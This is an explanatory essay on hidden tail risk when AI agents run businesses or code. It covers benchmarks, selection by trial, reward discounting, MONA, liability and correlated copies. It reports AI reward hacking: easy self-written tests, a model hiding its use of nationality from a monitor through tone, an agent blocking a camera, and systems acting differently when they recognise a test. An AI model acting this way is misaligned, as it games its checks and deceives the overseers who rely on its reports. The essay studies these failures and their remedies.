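Even in the successful run, the company had lost all its customers by day 420. CEO-Bench counts only the cash on the final day, so the score reflected some lost income but not the loss of customers the company would have needed on day 501. Short tests can also underrate models. In a 50-day version, no model finished with more money than it started with, although three made a profit over 500 days.

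These simulations are long for AI tests but short compared with the time many operational risks take to appear. The table shows how often an event with a 1% monthly chance would not occur during a single run. It includes *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), in which six agents ran the farmers, roasters and retailers of a coffee supply chain.

| Simulation | Length | Chance of no loss |
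|---|---|---|
| CoffeeBench | 90 days | 97% |
| E-Commerce Bench | 365 days | 89% |
| CEO-Bench | 500 days | 85% |

METR, a research organisation, produces the best-known measure of how long a task an AI can handle, but it was not designed to measure tail risk. It estimates the length of task that a system completes in half of its attempts, judged by how long a human expert would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used 228 tasks, 31 of which take an expert eight hours or more. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

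Testing agents on longer tasks would not be enough on its own to expose hidden tail risk, because the length of a job has little to do with how long its consequences take to appear. An engineer can switch off a backup check in a minute, and the company may not need the backup for eight years.

### Code that fails the next task

Research on software maintenance more directly measures the problems that a short test misses. Most coding tests start each task from code that human developers wrote. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 100 sequences of three changes from real Python projects and ran the later tasks twice, once with the agent starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own.

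Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own earlier code. The gap grew to 14 points if all the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass. In two-thirds of cases, that code already failed some of the earlier tests, and the agents rarely repaired it. Only 1.9% of later tasks that started from failing code ended with every test passing. The agents showed no disadvantage when the inherited code passed all its earlier tests and the next task still needed doing.

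An evaluation that stopped after one task would have missed these problems. But they arose most of the time, and rerunning the old tests would have exposed them within minutes, so they are not tail risk. *SWE-CI* (2026) also found that 20 models struggled to maintain code over long periods without breaking working features. Defects that pass every test are closer to hidden tail risk. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) cites earlier studies in which repeated revision by language models introduced such defects, though these may still cause frequent minor trouble rather than a rare disaster.

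### How a trial can replace a bonus

A manager may cut maintenance in the hope of a bonus or a promotion. An AI system receives neither, but somebody still has to choose which system to use. Suppose a company tries ten systems for a year in ten similar branches and keeps the one with the lowest costs. Nine of them do all the maintenance. The tenth skips some of it and has the lowest costs unless something breaks. If the chance of a breakdown is 1% each month, there is an 88.6% chance that the company will keep the tenth system.

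This can happen without anyone intending it. The tenth system might have skipped the maintenance because of a quirk in its training or a badly worded instruction, but the trial rewards the omission whatever the cause.

In practice, some branches will have a better year than others for unrelated reasons. If skipping maintenance saves twice the standard deviation of these differences, the tenth system wins about 60% of the time, compared with about 9% if skipping saved nothing. More candidates make the problem worse. If two of the ten systems neglect different things, there is a 98.7% chance that at least one of them gets through the year without a loss.

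### Teaching a system with delayed rewards

In reinforcement learning, the equivalent of deferring a bonus is holding back part of the reward until the consequences of a decision are known. A manager may be careful before any loss occurs because she fears losing her deferred bonus, but the training software can adjust an AI system only after a loss has happened, at least in a simulation.

The software must then work out which decisions caused the loss. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. If an agent makes 50 decisions a day and a machine breaks after 200 days, the software has to trace one bad result back through 10,000 decisions, nearly all of which had nothing to do with the breakdown.

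*Planning or Learning* (Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat, 2026) examined this with six machine bearings and one repair crew, using records of real bearings that ran for between 515 and 2,803 time steps before failing. Each service cost 25, and each failure cost between 100 and 10,000. A planning program that searched 20 steps ahead under a rule forbidding failures had none. Systems trained by reinforcement learning to minimise costs kept having failures, even when the cost of failure was high.

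One reason is that most reinforcement learning discounts the future. It multiplies a loss that is *k* steps away by γᵏ, where γ is slightly below 1. The table shows how much a loss of 10,000 counts after discounting.

| Steps until the loss | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,660 | 9,048 |
| 500 | 66 | 6,064 |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 3,677 |

With a γ of 0.99, a failure 1,000 steps away counts for much less than the 25 that a service costs. A well-trained system could still service each bearing shortly before it failed, when the loss was near, but it would have to learn this by trial and error. Lee and colleagues found a bias towards doing no maintenance when the bearings lasted longer than the period that carried much weight after discounting.

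The cost formula may have added to the neglect. It charged 1 per step for each running bearing but nothing for the output lost when a bearing stopped. A bearing that failed at step 515 and stayed broken would save 7,485 in running costs by the end of the 8,000-step test. Before discounting, that saving is larger than every failure penalty except the one of 10,000.

Multiplying the penalty during training had almost no effect. A stricter rule forced the system to service something whenever a working bearing had less than a quarter of its life left. This prevented more failures, though not all, and raised costs considerably. Lee and colleagues suggested that training on long-run average cost, which doesn't discount distant losses, might do better, but they didn't test this.

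Waiting for results is also a problem with AI systems. The developer doesn't have to pay the system extra to wait, as a firm would an impatient manager, but does need results before the system is out of date. If a company waited four years to score each decision, as long as UK banks wait to pay the last part of a bonus, it would mostly learn how to improve a system it no longer used. A simulation can compress those years into hours, but the system then learns only about the failures that the simulation's designers thought to include.

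### Approving a step instead of waiting for the result

The overseer can also judge each step when the system takes it, without waiting for the outcome. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a training method on this principle. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest total of present and future rewards. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", favours the action with the highest value of

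reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, and it must not depend on what happens afterwards. The system therefore gains nothing from an action that makes a later reward easier to collect, unless the overseer also thinks the action is good.

Farquhar and colleagues wanted to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps, each useless without the others. They compared their method, MONA, with ordinary training in three experiments, using the same rewards for both.

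In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for tests that were correct, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy, such as a set in which every answer was the same. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward and wrote better code. (The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, so that there would be something for training to improve.)

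The second experiment used invented loan applications in which nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality and then decide using only the rewritten version, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the monitor but made better decisions than it could have without knowing the nationality. It described the same finances more critically for applicants of some nationalities and then used the tone to decide. With MONA, changing the nationality on an application made no difference to the results.

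The penalty may not have caused the concealment, even though the system appears to have learned to hide from its monitor. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still encoded nationality in the tone.

The third experiment was a simple game in which a system earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw the first box go in. Systems trained to look far enough ahead learned to block the camera and push in both boxes, but the one trained with MONA did not.

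MONA works only if the overseer's judgment is independent of results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on how well a fixed second model did with the rewritten applications, the hidden use of nationality came back. MONA also prevents a system from learning an excellent strategy that its overseer doesn't recognise as good. The researchers did not recommend it for the AI systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought people could still catch by monitoring.

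None of the three experiments involved a rare loss, but the backup example shows how MONA would handle one. Skipping a check saves $10,000 now. An overseer who knows about the 1% risk lowers approval for skipping by $20,000, so the system learns to do the check without anyone first losing data. If the overseer thinks the risk is only 0.1%, the deduction is $2,000 and the system learns to skip the check. As with charging a trader in advance for expected losses, someone has to estimate the probability.

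Skipping a check is also a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues stressed that MONA doesn't prevent single-step reward hacking. MONA should help more when risk builds up through many harmless-looking steps, like the share purchases of Lo's second fund, because a purchase would earn no credit for the later profits it made possible.

### Who pays after a loss

An AI system has no money to claw back. Its developer can retrain or withdraw it, but that doesn't compensate anyone.

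An employer could still penalize the people around the system financially. If a manager earned a bonus for the savings from installing it, the employer could defer that bonus and cut it after a loss. Clawing back a bonus already paid would be harder, because the manager could reply that the system had passed every test.

The system's developer or the company that deployed it can also be liable. The deployer decides what the system may do and can monitor its daily operation, while the developer knows more about its training. If the law made only one of them pay, the other would have less reason to act on what it knew.

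Liability is a weak deterrent when the loss exceeds what the responsible company can pay. Suppose a developer with $100 million in assets supplies an AI agent to 1,000 companies, and there is a 1% chance each year that a single flaw costs all of them $2 million each. The total loss would be $2 billion, or $20 million a year on average. But the developer can pay at most $100 million, so its own expected cost is $1 million a year. Like shareholders in a bank with very little capital, it would bear a small share of a large loss.

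Compulsory insurance would make the developer pay in advance. An insurer that covered the whole $2 billion would charge at least $20 million a year and would want to inspect the system before setting a price. However, it would have to estimate the 1% risk from little experience, because developers replace their systems often. An insurer that guessed 0.1% might charge $2 million, and would then be selling underpriced crash insurance itself. Any insurer would also need enough capital to pay 1,000 claims at once.

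### Putting the system through a crisis

Inspection could improve more than any other remedy. An overseer can't make a human manager relive October 2008, but can copy a program and run it through as many simulated crises as the budget allows. Lo's second fund was dangerous because of what it would buy after prices fell. If a program traded the same way, the overseer could simulate the fall and see what it bought.

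Many simulated runs can also replace many years of observation. If each of 100 one-year runs has an independent 1% chance of a loss each month, about 11 of them should include a loss. But the simulation must contain the relevant failure at a realistic rate. Five runs through the same year, as in E-Commerce Bench, can't show how a model would cope with different disasters.

An overseer should observe what the system does rather than ask it what it would do. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and Li, 2025) reports that language-model agents correctly answered more than 98% of questions about whether actions such as deleting every file on a computer were risky. When the agents carried out tasks themselves, they passed fewer than 26% of the safety tests. Adding a separate program to check each proposed action cut the number of risky actions by 55.3%.

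A system may also behave differently when it recognises a test, much as European banks sold risky securities before a central bank review and bought more afterwards. The overseer can make tests harder to recognise by building them from the company's ordinary records and changing only the event being tested.

Even a good inspection achieves little if nobody acts on the findings. BP's auditors found many of the problems at Texas City before the explosion, but fixing them still required the company to spend money.

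### A hundred copies

A company that is happy with an AI system can install it in every branch, and the system's developer can sell it to competitors. Suppose 100 companies use copies of the system that skips maintenance, and each company has a 1% chance of a breakdown every month. The table compares breakdowns that happen independently with breakdowns that all have the same cause.

| | Separate causes | One shared cause |
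|---|---|---|
| Average number of breakdowns a month | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no breakdown anywhere in three months | 5% | 97% |
| Chance of no breakdown anywhere in a year | Less than 0.001% | 88.6% |
| Most likely number at the first breakdown | 1 | 100 |

When failures have separate causes, having many copies of an agent is an advantage. At least one customer's machine will probably break within three months, and the developer can then correct all the copies before most customers are affected. A hundred human managers would each have to learn the lesson themselves, and might never hear about one another's accidents.

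Customers get no such warning when their failures share a cause. Bearings tend to wear out one at a time, but an attacker who finds an unpatched flaw can use it against every company that has it. Copies of one system, like the funds in Lo's model, could look unrelated until a crisis hit them all.

Copies of an AI agent with the same instructions are more likely than human managers to all skip the same check, such as testing the backups. Human managers also copy one another, as Rajan described, but they differ in habits and experience, so one of them may insist on the test.

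### How this differs from cheating at a game

Early examples of reward hacking were easy to spot. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program that had learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, so the program drove its boat in circles and hit the same three targets repeatedly. It scored higher on average than human players without finishing the race, but anyone who watched for a few minutes could see what had gone wrong.

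If an agent stopped testing backups, an observer would see a business running normally at a slightly lower cost. Even an expert who noticed might not call it a mistake, because some checks do waste money and low inventory is often efficient. The boat-racing program was different, because its designers knew at once that it was not supposed to go in circles.

The comparison with fund managers has limits. An AI system collects no fees and has no career to advance. Traders at UBS found routine checks tedious, but an AI system doesn't, so a clear instruction to carry them out may be enough. The failures in these studies were also mostly visible, since agents went bankrupt before the test ended or left code that failed tests anyone could rerun. The closest example to hidden tail risk is the thin cash reserves of the top earners in E-Commerce Bench, but it is unclear whether holding so little cash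 was reckless.

The comparison holds better for the people who choose the system. They have a short record and a reason to prefer low costs, and they may have installed the system everywhere before the loss arrives. But their mistake is easier to avoid than a fund investor's, because they can usually see what the system does each day. In the trial of ten systems, a company that checked the maintenance logs as well as the costs could have rejected the tenth system within weeks, if it knew which maintenance mattered.
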